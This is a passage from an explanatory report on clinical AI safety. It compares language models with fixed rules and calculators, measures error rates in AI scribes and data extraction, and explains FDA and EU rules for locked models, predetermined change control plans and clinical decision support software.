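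Other researchers have made the missing comparison. *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell, Chu and colleagues, 2025) reports 10,000 trials of models with and without aids such as purpose-built calculators. *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (Kumar, Seifi and colleagues, 2025) compares a chatbot that calls verified calculators with an ordinary language model. Zhong's group used 1,100 test notes from the MedCalc-Bench benchmark, which covers 55 medical calculators.

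Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, tested rule-following instead of arithmetic. They used a language model and, separately, a set of fixed rules to choose which of nine treatment scenarios in the clinical guidelines applied to each lung cancer patient. Both were given the same facts about the patients.

| Experiment | Model alone, correct | With fixed rules or calculators, correct |
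|---|---|---|
| Goodell and colleagues, LLaMA-based models | 12% | 84% |
| Goodell and colleagues, GPT-based models | 36% | 95% |
| Kumar and colleagues, questions in full sentences | 62% | 86% |
| Kumar and colleagues, questions in medical shorthand | 62% | 79% |
| Zhong and colleagues, same small model in both | 69% | 87% |
| Lu and colleagues, best prompt for the model | 60% | 80% |

Much of the advantage in calculation may come from supplying the right formula. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) pasted each calculator's specification into the prompt and raised a mid-range model's accuracy from 52% to 82%. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that GPT-5.2 would reach 95–97%, assuming it would solve every case the weaker model solved, but GPT-5.2 also had search and other tools.

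In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) tested arithmetic alone by giving models the formula and the correct values. The models either calculated the answer directly or wrote a short program for a computer to run. Using a program raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from 83% to 91%. A 7-billion-parameter model gained three percentage points, which could have been chance.

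A stronger model can also write its own calculator for each case. Zhong and colleagues cite 86.2% accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a code interpreter, against 86.7% for their own system, a difference they do not treat as statistically significant. Their system uses a much smaller model to read the notes, so fixed calculators may still be the cheaper way to reach that accuracy.

The lung cancer experiment is stronger evidence, because the model had the guidelines' entry rules word for word and the same facts as the rule engine. Its choice still matched the scenario in the clinicians' plans only 60% of the time. Telling it to reason step by step did not help, and adding nine worked examples lowered the figure to 35%. The gap between the model and the rule engine was widest for cancers that had spread, where the rule engine matched the plans in 87% of cases and the model with the best prompt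 matched them in 52%. However, Lu and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a current frontier model might follow the guidelines much better.

With fixed rules, staff can also tell which cases need another method, an advantage that accuracy figures can hide. The hand-written library that Ocampo Osorio's group tested covers 22 of the 55 calculators. Given correct values, it answered all 440 of its cases correctly and returned no answer for the other 660. The larger model with a program attempted nearly every case and got 9% of cases wrong, so a hospital might reasonably prefer the library.

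Fixed rules can be wrong too. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators. One calculator misspelled "liver disease", so no patient with liver disease received points for it. Ocampo Osorio's group flagged 16 of the 55 formulas for possible problems with their version, use or coefficients, and newer guidelines had replaced four of them.

In Zhong's system, GPT-5.5 wrote the calculators, including one that converts between steroids. That calculator searched for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", found the shorter word inside the longer one, and returned a dose of 4.89 milligrams instead of 6.03. An error like this affects every similar patient until someone notices it, but a well-chosen test can expose it and one correction can remove it, which is rarely true of the mistakes a language model makes when it answers directly.

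These experiments show that AI can stay out of the decision logic while the system runs, even if it helped write the rules beforehand. Lu's group used GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to draft the rule code, then reviewed and froze it before testing. None of the experiments tested logic that changes itself in service.

AI can also influence the decision by choosing which rules to run. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a review, recommends that validated tools do the computing while language models "route, explain, and contextualize". But choosing which calculator to use for a patient is itself a clinical decision. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested models and people on choosing calculators, using 100 questions. The best model scored 66%, and two people averaged 79.5%. Newer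 models may do better, but a calculator cannot detect that it is the wrong one for the patient.

### How often the inputs are wrong

The language model in Zhong's system filled in 97.5% of fields correctly, and each calculator needs about six fields. If errors were independent, about 14% of cases would have at least one wrong field. In fact, 80 of the 1,100 cases (7%) had both a wrong field and a wrong answer. Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, and some wrong fields do not change the answer.

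One of these errors concerned a man taking atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. To match the benchmark's answer, the model had to infer that he had high cholesterol, but it entered "false", and his heart risk score came out as 4 instead of 5. Inferring a condition from a prescription is a clinical judgement, so in such cases part of the decision takes place during extraction, even though the scoring rule is fixed.

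Error rates depend heavily on the task. An audit in *Dementia-R1* (2026) found that a model had extracted 589 of 600 values correctly from clinical notes. *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026) tested models on filling in a 185-field form from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The best model averaged 86%, or about 26 wrong fields per report. It did better than people on dates and measurements but worse on negation and clinical terms.

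Missing information is a particular problem. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested how well models compile medication lists and found that every model omitted more drugs than it invented, whatever the data format. A range check can reject an impossible dose, but it can't test a drug that is missing from the list. A rule that warns about drug interactions will also miss any interactions involving that drug.

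A system that uses its language model less often is less exposed to the model's errors. In *Who labels best?*, fixed rules labelled CT reports on blood clots in the lungs, and a language model handled only the reports on which the rules failed. This raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false findings, from 0.81 to 0.99. This approach works only if the system can detect when the rules have failed.

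The notes themselves may also come from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for a clinician to sign. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Of the 565 notes, 31% contained at least one error that AI models upheld on review, under instructions to reject doubtful findings.

Some of the errors would affect the output of a dosing rule. One clinician prescribed up to two 500-milligram paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, would have prevented some errors. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure from 31% to 25%.

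In a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strictly reviewers defined an error. In Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 AI-drafted notes from their own clinics. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and errors that could cause serious harm in 5.3%. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and relied partly on memory, so they may have missed some errors.

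Error rates look much lower when counted per sentence. Fox's group cites an annotation of 12,999 sentences, of which 1.47% contained invented content. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 25-sentence note would have a 31% chance of containing at least one such sentence.

AI scribes can also pass on mistakes that people made earlier. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into the notes and another carried 12. If a language model then accurately copies a patient's wrong weight from such a note, an extraction test counts the field as correct. Testing only the scribe or only the extraction model therefore understates the risk.

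### When fixed rules act on false facts

Lu's group measured how much a rule engine depends on its inputs by degrading them and leaving the rules unchanged. The rules matched the clinicians' scenario in 67% of cases when given structured facts and a cancer stage worked out in a separate step, but in only 25% when given a free-text summary and a stage the language model had guessed.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that this weakness does not require AI. The aircraft's MCAS software was conventional, fixed flight-control logic. Boeing designed it to make the aircraft handle like earlier models when the nose pointed too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). It used a sensor to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and pushed the nose down when that angle was too large.

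On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. That sensor was the only source of data for the MCAS software, according to the catalogue summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation. The sensor's false reading indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS pushed it down. The aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, a similar malfunction led to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

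The sensor only partly explains the crash. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that investigators listed nine contributing factors. The aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, but that crew's defect report was incomplete and nobody corrected the fault. AVweb's *Lion Air* adds that Boeing had made incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond and that multiple alerts overwhelmed the crew. The pilots were supposed to be the last safeguard, but they had not received adequate information about MCAS.

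MCAS satisfied both of the claims that people make about safe systems, since it had no AI in its decision logic and that logic did not change itself in service. But it lacked a good check on its input. The aircraft had a second angle-of-attack sensor, whose reading differed from the faulty one's by about 20 degrees. Comparing the two would have exposed the fault, while a simple range check on one sensor might not have. Boeing's redesigned software compares the sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree.

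### How the wording can decide

A system can calculate the right result and still mislead its user by leaving something out, even if everything it says is true. In the SymptomWise test, the consensus diagnosis was among the top five diseases in 37 cases, among the top three in 34, and first in 30. A language model that summarised the list by naming only the top three diseases would omit the consensus diagnosis in three cases where the rules had found it, and one that named only the first would omit it in seven.

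A design may explicitly let the language model make part of the decision. Lu's group built a system in which the fixed rules sometimes return several acceptable treatments and the language model selects one. On a benchmark where several options could remain, the system beat the best alternative by less than half a percentage point.

Emphasis can change the meaning of a note too. In one consultation in Fox's study, the clinician described sudden weight gain as a reason to seek urgent contact, but the scribe attached it to the instructions for booking a routine appointment. Another note recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. One product repeatedly recorded the clinician's advice but omitted the working diagnosis that explained it.

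*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, notes that deciding what is relevant and what to omit requires judgement. Scribes may also keep an earlier statement after the speaker has corrected it, which *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* lists among their predictable faults. A check that looks only for words from the conversation would accept such a statement, because someone did say it.

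Automatic checks are much better at finding additions than omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of using a language model to review notes. Each method scored pairs of notes, each pair made up of a correct note and a copy with one error. The methods gave the flawed copy a lower score in 79–94% of pairs when the error was added or altered information, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission, compared with 50% for guessing.

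Detection of omissions improved when the model first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two versions detected 37% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones, which is still poor for a final safety check.

A rule engine makes the task easier because it produces a short list of results. Conventional code can require the text to include the drug, dose, unit, frequency and every warning. A fixed template can put warnings first and prevent the model from changing the order of a ranked list. These restrictions make the text less flexible, but they let the people who wrote the template, rather than the model, decide what to leave out and what to emphasize.

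### Four wrong doses in a thousand

An example with invented numbers shows how errors pass through the whole arrangement. A hospital uses a fixed rule to calculate 1,000 doses. The language model misreads the inputs for 2% of them, which would produce 20 wrong doses. Automatic checks catch 60% of the errors, leaving eight. A human reviewer catches half of those, so four wrong doses reach patients:

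1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 4

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is as likely to catch an error that passed the checks as any other error. This is often too optimistic. The software and the reviewer would both reject a weight of 1,540 kilograms, but they may both accept a mistaken entry of 154 kilograms.

Suppose the checks catch 12 of the 20 errors and the reviewer alone would catch 10. The number of wrong doses then depends on how many errors both would catch.

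| Errors both would catch | Errors the reviewer adds | Wrong doses that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 |

In the last row, the automatic checks already catch everything the reviewer would have found, so the reviewer prevents no wrong doses in practice despite a 50% catch rate when tested alone. A hospital should therefore measure reviewers on errors that have passed the automatic checks. It should also expect reviewers to differ. In Taylor's pilot, the average share of words that each physician changed in their AI-drafted notes ranged from 2% to 69%.

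The 20 errors may also share a cause. If one clinic switches to recording weights in pounds, every patient from that clinic could get the wrong dose. If the wrong weight is already in the note, a reviewer who compares the extracted field with the note will find that they match.

A range check cannot distinguish a misread weight from the correct weight of a heavy patient, so an independent source would help more, as it would have on the 737 MAX. The system could compare each weight with the patient's last measurement, provided that measurement did not come from the same note. If this caught six of the eight errors in the last row, two wrong doses would remain.

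## Clinical software: locked models and updates approved in advance

An estimated error rate, such as four wrong doses in a thousand, is useful only if someone decides whether it is acceptable. The manufacturer of a medical device makes that judgement first, and a regulator reviews it. AI devices go through much the same process as other medical software, and the process works best for a product that doesn't change after release.

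### From hazard list to authorisation

Manufacturers analyse risk using ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices. They list the hazards, work out how each could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. In the hospital example, the hazard is a wrong dose. If four doses in a thousand are wrong and one wrong dose in twenty injures the patient, the probability of injury per dose is 0.004 × 0.05, or one in 5,000. The manufacturer compares this with a limit it chose beforehand, because ISO 14971 does not specify an acceptable level of risk.

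A manufacturer that finds the risk too high has to reduce it. Under the standard, a safer design takes priority, then a protective measure, then a warning. For the hospital system, these could be reading the weight directly from an electronic scale, comparing it with the patient's last measurement, and telling the nurse to check it. The manufacturer then estimates the remaining risk and revises the analysis as users send reports.

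Developers follow IEC 62304, a standard for planning, building, testing and maintaining medical software. They assign the software to class A if its failure could not cause injury, class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause serious injury or death. Class C requires the most evidence, including a detailed design for every unit of code. When developers choose the class, they assume that the software will fail, so they don't have to estimate a very low failure rate.

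A neural network fits IEC 62304 only partly, because its trained parameters have no design to document. Most evidence about them has to come from clinical validation, in which the manufacturer runs the finished model on patients' data and compares its outputs with a trusted diagnosis. Two common measures are *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and *specificity*, the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag.

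In its guidance on AI devices, the FDA recommends testing a model on data that was not used to develop it, generally from different hospitals than the training data. A trusted diagnosis to compare the software's output against can be hard to obtain. For the lung scan software Fibresolve, a panel of specialists settled each diagnosis, with surgical tissue samples available for 94.7% of the patients. Such a test measures whether the software agrees with the specialists, but not whether patients do better when their doctors use it.

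Most AI devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, the *predicate*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 159 of which took this route. Manufacturers cited 141 different predicates, 50 of which were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity, so outsiders often cannot judge how good the clinical evidence was.

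After release, manufacturers and hospitals report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. This works for a device that breaks down, but Afdideh and colleagues point out that a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event. They cite a review that found 943 reports about 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023 and judged the system insufficient for assessing their safety. If a program's sensitivity fell from 85% to 80%, the extra missed cases would be scattered across many hospitals, and each would look like an ordinary miss.

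### How many devices there are

According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices contained 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. The true total may be higher, because the FDA does not consider the list exhaustive. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, from The Medical Futurist, reports that none of the listed devices uses generative AI or a large language model.

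Afdideh's group describes the marketed devices as generally locked, so they support only the claim that decision logic does not change itself in service.

### What locking costs

A locked model stays the same while its surroundings change. A hospital may buy new scanners, start serving an older population or adopt a new treatment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that such changes gradually reduce a static model's accuracy. Written rules also age, like the outdated formulas in the clinical calculator benchmark, but a clinician can read a rule and notice that it is out of date.

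The published results for Fibresolve show how much accuracy can depend on the data. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, and distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1 had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 90% on its developers' validation data. On 300 patients from two US centres, the same version had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 87%.

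The type of scan seems to explain part of the drop. Fibresolve's developers intend it for diagnostic CT scans with thin slices, and on those, version 1 flagged 22 of 40 IPF patients (55%). That leaves 12 flagged among the other 43 (28%), whose scans had thicker slices or came from examinations not dedicated to diagnosing lung disease. The two groups contain different patients, so the scans may not explain the whole gap between them. Models also tend to do better on data from their own development.

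This difference is between sets of patients and does not show that the model got worse over the years. But a hospital that switched to thicker slices after installing Fibresolve could see a similar drop without any change to the software.

Retraining the model is the obvious remedy, but a significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In the 2024 data from Almarie's group, the median 510(k) review took 151 days, not counting the manufacturer's preparation time. A manufacturer that wanted to update a model every few months would nearly always have a submission under review.

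### The predetermined change control plan

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get a set of future changes approved together with the device. Congress added these plans to US law in December 2022 for all kinds of devices. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact.

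The *description of modifications* lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer might retrain the model on new data of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or improve performance for a patient group that was scarce in the original data. The device must keep its intended use. The description also states how often updates will occur, whether software or people will implement them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

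The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four matters:

- how the manufacturer will collect new data and keep test data separate from training data;
- which parts of the model it will retrain, and what will trigger retraining;
- which tests the new version must pass, with the pass marks fixed in advance;
- how it will deliver the update, inform users and monitor the results.

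If a new version fails a test and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it records the failure and does not release the change. The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could each look acceptable but together make the device much worse.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks. It also considers the changes in combination, because a retrained model and a new type of scanner might each be safe alone but work badly together.

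The FDA's guidance includes hypothetical examples that show where a plan stops.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retrain to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity staying inside a set margin | Claim to predict a patient's decline before it starts |
| Skin lesion software | Run on smartphones whose cameras meet a set specification | Use images from a thermal camera, or serve patients directly |
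| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Retrain to find more misplaced tubes | Also look for collapsed lungs |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retrain for patients with a particular condition | Make the same change, but test it against a different reference diagnosis from the one in the protocol |

In the ventilator example, the advance approval no longer applied because the manufacturer could not follow the agreed test method, even though it made exactly the change it had planned. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, for which the FDA can seek seizure or an injunction.

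The FDA approves this procedure in advance and does not see the test results for later versions before they are released, so patients depend on the manufacturer to run the tests properly and to hold back a version that fails.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve is one of the few devices with published results for an update made under such a plan. Version 1 used only the CT scan. The one change in version 2, which the developers had specified in advance, was a second neural network that takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out after a deep breath) as well as the scan. Version 2 combines the outputs of both networks. If any of the additional information is missing, the software uses version 1.

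Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Using the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because differences between patients cannot favour either version. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
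| Sensitivity, 83 patients with IPF | 34 flagged (41.0%) | 37 flagged (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, 217 patients without IPF | 188 unflagged (86.6%) | 191 unflagged (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required version 2 to be *non-inferior*, meaning not worse than version 1 by more than a margin fixed in advance, here 10 percentage points. A new version passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above −10. The lower ends of the intervals were −1.2 for sensitivity and −0.5 for specificity, so version 2 passed easily on both.

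Passing this test does not show that version 2 is better. Both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no improvement or a slight decline. The two versions disagreed on only ten of the 300 patients, and the counts imply that version 2 was correct for eight of them and version 1 for two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

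The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 from a standard test for paired data. The test appears to have compared only how often the versions flagged someone, and each version flagged 63 patients in total. The result is therefore little evidence of whether one version was right more often than the other.

A margin of 10 points is also generous for software that finds 41% of cases. If version 2 had found three fewer IPF patients than version 1 instead of three more, the confidence interval would have run from −9.1 to +1.2, and version 2 would still have passed. The developers based the margin on the uncertainty in version 1's results, which is a statistical reason rather than a clinical one. A tighter margin would have required more patients.

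The evidence is also weaker than a new test group would have provided, because these 300 patients were already the test group in the study that supported version 1's authorisation. The developers kept them separate from the training data, but already knew how version 1 had performed on them.

The data also cannot show whether version 2 corrects for changes in medical practice. The test cases came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018, and the developers trained the new network on the same development data as version 1. Version 2 uses more information about each patient, but it was not trained on more recent patients. For people with well-preserved lung function, who are the hardest to diagnose, sensitivity was 11.8% in both versions.

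The authors' affiliations include IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve, and the paper describes the work as the authors' own development. The company gains from a favourable result, and the case-level outputs are available only on request. The figures may still be right, but an independent team testing both versions on recent patients from other hospitals would provide much stronger evidence.

The study supports the procedure more strongly than the product. It shows that a manufacturer can commit to a change and a pass mark, make the change, and publish a comparison that others can criticise. The learned model remained in the decision logic throughout and changed only when people updated it.

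### Automatic updates and continuous learning

The FDA writes in the guidance that it will also consider plans in which software, rather than people, makes the changes automatically, which it also calls "continuous learning". At a January 2025 webinar (transcript in FDA's *Final Guidance*, 2025), the agency's Nicholas Petrick confirmed that the guidance applies to adaptive devices. Officials strongly encouraged manufacturers to discuss such plans with the FDA before submitting them.

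The FDA suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what automatic updates may do, but does not specify them for any type of device. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that leaving such matters to individual consultations could lead to inconsistent advice across companies.

Testing is a greater obstacle to continuous updates than getting permission. Every change in a plan needs an evaluation on separate, representative test data with trusted diagnoses, so a device that updated itself after each patient would need a new evaluation each time. A manufacturer could instead retrain in batches and release only the versions that pass, but the result would still be a series of locked models, even if the releases were automatic.

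If each hospital's copy of the model learned from its own patients, a hundred hospitals could end up with a hundred different models. Each model would need its own test data, and good results at one hospital would be weaker evidence about the models at the others.

AEGIS, which Afdideh's group tested on sepsis prediction, is a proposed system for automating the release decision. It gives a verdict on each newly retrained model (approve, approve conditionally, refer to clinicians, or reject) and can raise a separate alarm about the model already in use. It did both after a batch of 100 patients with extreme values, approving the new model based on the standard test set and raising the alarm because the released model had failed on the new batch.

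The group also tested whether AEGIS could detect a real difference between two hospitals. A batch from the second hospital scored higher for drift than one from the first about 82% of the time with batches of 25 patients, and every time with batches of 100 or more. At the chosen threshold, the detector raised no false alarms and flagged every batch of 500 or more patients from the second hospital.

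This detector responds only to changes in the model's inputs. It would miss a change in how those inputs relate to outcomes, for example if giving antibiotics earlier began to prevent sepsis in patients whose vital signs used to predict it. A hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes to find that kind of change.

The verdicts also depend heavily on how people set the rules. One retrained sepsis model went to clinicians for review because its sensitivity of 70.2% was 2.1 points below the reference. The next was approved with a sensitivity of 69.7%, so the difference in verdicts must have come from something other than sensitivity. Afdideh and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative and say that those for a real product would need to come from a risk analysis under ISO 14971.

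It is unclear whether any device the FDA has authorised learns continuously. The description of marketed devices as "generally locked" allows for exceptions. The FDA's public list would not identify them, because its entries consist of details such as the device's name, company, medical specialty and decision date, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The guidance shows only that the FDA is willing to consider such a device.

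### Who uses the plans

Almarie's group found change control plans in 28 of the 168 devices it studied from 2024, or 17%. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The group used the FDA's list as of May 2025. A later version contains 253 AI devices for 2024, according to FDA Law Blog. If none of the additional 85 had a plan, the share would fall to 11%.

Carvalho (2025) gives a much lower total of 15 AI devices with a plan across all years to the end of 2024. The two figures cannot both be right if they count the same thing, but by either count, few AI devices had a plan.

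Low uptake in 2024 may be a poor guide to demand since then. The FDA published the final guidance only that December, and the median review took more than five months, so nearly all of that year's manufacturers had applied before it came out. Plans are also optional, and a manufacturer adding one to a device already on sale needs a new submission.

The work involved may also put companies off, because a manufacturer has to design and justify tests for changes it may never make. Ropes & Gray wrote in its analysis of the 2024 guidance that it remained to be seen whether this effort would make updates faster.

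### Europe's proposal and the limits of foresight

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an update to an AI model may count as a significant change and require a new conformity assessment, the European counterpart of authorisation. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices with static models. The European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to the regulation in December 2025, and the proposal was still in the legislative process in late August 2026.

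The EU's AI Act already exempts some changes planned in advance from a new assessment under that law. But medical devices must also satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, so this exemption alone does not give manufacturers what the FDA offers.

Freyer's group, which includes an author from the device manufacturer Philips, welcomes the proposal but argues that it doesn't go far enough. A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee when applying, and makers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee them. The group adds that in the US, a plan's flexibility has depended on what the regulator will accept.

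The objection is correct, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A manufacturer must plan how it will respond to a fall in accuracy, but it does not have to foresee the cause. In its plan, it could commit to retraining the model on recent scans of the same type if sensitivity drops below a set level, and to releasing the new version only if it passes the agreed tests. That would cover an ageing population, a new treatment or an unforeseen cause, as long as the same kind of retraining fixed the problem.

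A plan cannot cover a change that needs a new kind of test. If the feeding tube software in the FDA's example starts looking for collapsed lungs, the agreed tests for misplaced tubes don't measure its accuracy on the new task. The change requires a new review for the same reason that regulators are wary of logic that changes itself. In both cases, nobody has yet gathered evidence about the changed system.

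Some AI systems are suited neither to locking nor to an update plan approved in advance. Freyer and colleagues mention agents that look up information in databases such as PubMed, a catalogue of medical research that grows daily. Such an agent's advice could change with each new article it retrieved, even if its parameters stayed locked for years, and a manufacturer could not list every future article in a plan.

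## Who makes the diagnosis: rules that leave the decision to a clinician

In the United States, an AI agent that searches medical research for a doctor may not count as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device, if a health professional can check the recommendations and makes the decision herself.

### The four criteria

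Software has to meet all four criteria to qualify. The manufacturer must intend it:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as studies and guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
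4. to enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The first two concern inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a continuous glucose monitor produces a pattern, and software that analyses that pattern is a device. Software may summarise a radiologist's written findings, but it is a device if it also measures the tumour on the scan. An ordinary photograph counts as a medical image when software analyses it for a medical purpose.

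Under the third criterion, the user must be a health professional, such as a nurse or pharmacist, so software that advises patients or their carers falls outside the exclusion. The output must also leave room for the professional's judgement. A ranked list of treatments qualifies, but an instruction to give one particular treatment generally does not.

None of the criteria depends on whether the software contains AI. The FDA's examples of devices include a scoring algorithm that takes a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a drug. It counts as a device because the decision is specific and urgent. A trained model that suggests follow-up options without urgency could be exempt from device regulation, so the exclusion doesn't show that a product's decision logic is free of AI. The exclusion also doesn't require a locked model, although an adaptive model would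 have trouble meeting the fourth criterion, since its published test results would soon describe an older version.

### What the professional must be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that manufacturers provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, with the data and the results;
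- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

The recommendations apply no matter how complex the software is, and even if the algorithm is a trade secret. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests showing the most relevant information first, with further detail available.

Two of the agency's examples show how much depends on disclosure. The first, a tool that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, meets the criterion because it shows how the patient's data match the criteria in the guidelines and points out missing data. The second, which suggests what to do after a routine mammogram, fails because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the medical record it uses, whether its validation data were independent of its training data, or which variables most influenced the result. It fails even though the doctor has plenty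 of time and the developers trained the tool on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites.

All of these faults are in what the manufacturer discloses, so the same trained model might qualify with a fuller label and a better display. The FDA describes a similar pair of tools, one for cancer and one for depression, that rank treatments using a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool qualifies because the doctor can read the full study reports and see which studies best match her patient. The depression tool doesn't let the doctor do either, so it is a device.

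The criterion tests whether the manufacturer intends to enable review, so software can satisfy it even if busy doctors never look at the evidence. Labels cannot fix this weakness. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design works.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software drew criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced it on 6 January 2026 and issued a small correction on 29 January.

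Under the 2022 guidance, software outside device regulation could only provide a list of options, as the law firm Hooper Lundy notes. The main change is that the FDA now accepts a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software could recommend a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

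Legally, such software still fails the third criterion and remains a device. The FDA has said only that it does not intend to enforce the requirements, and it could reverse that policy without Congress. The change also makes review harder, because a doctor who sees one option instead of three can agree without comparing it with the alternatives the software ruled out.

The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions has changed less than it appears to. In 2022, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion. National Law Review reported that the version of 6 January removed most of that language but left it in at least one place, perhaps by oversight, and that the correction of 29 January deleted the rest. The FDA now considers urgency under the fourth criterion, along with the level of automation, for which it sets no scale or threshold.

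Software for urgent decisions still fails the FDA's test, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA adds that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Software that predicts a heart attack or stroke can therefore avoid enforcement if it predicts one at some point in the future, but not if it predicts one in the next 24 hours.

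### Three products

The table applies the criteria to three kinds of product from the FDA's examples.

| Criterion | Tool that matches a patient to guidelines | Software that reads CT scans for stroke | Urgent sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| 2. Uses medical information | Meets | Fails | Meets |
| 3. Recommends, without directing | Meets | Fails | Fails |
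| 4. Basis open to review | Meets, if it shows how the patient fits the guideline | Cannot change the outcome | Fails |
| Result | Not a device | Device | Device |

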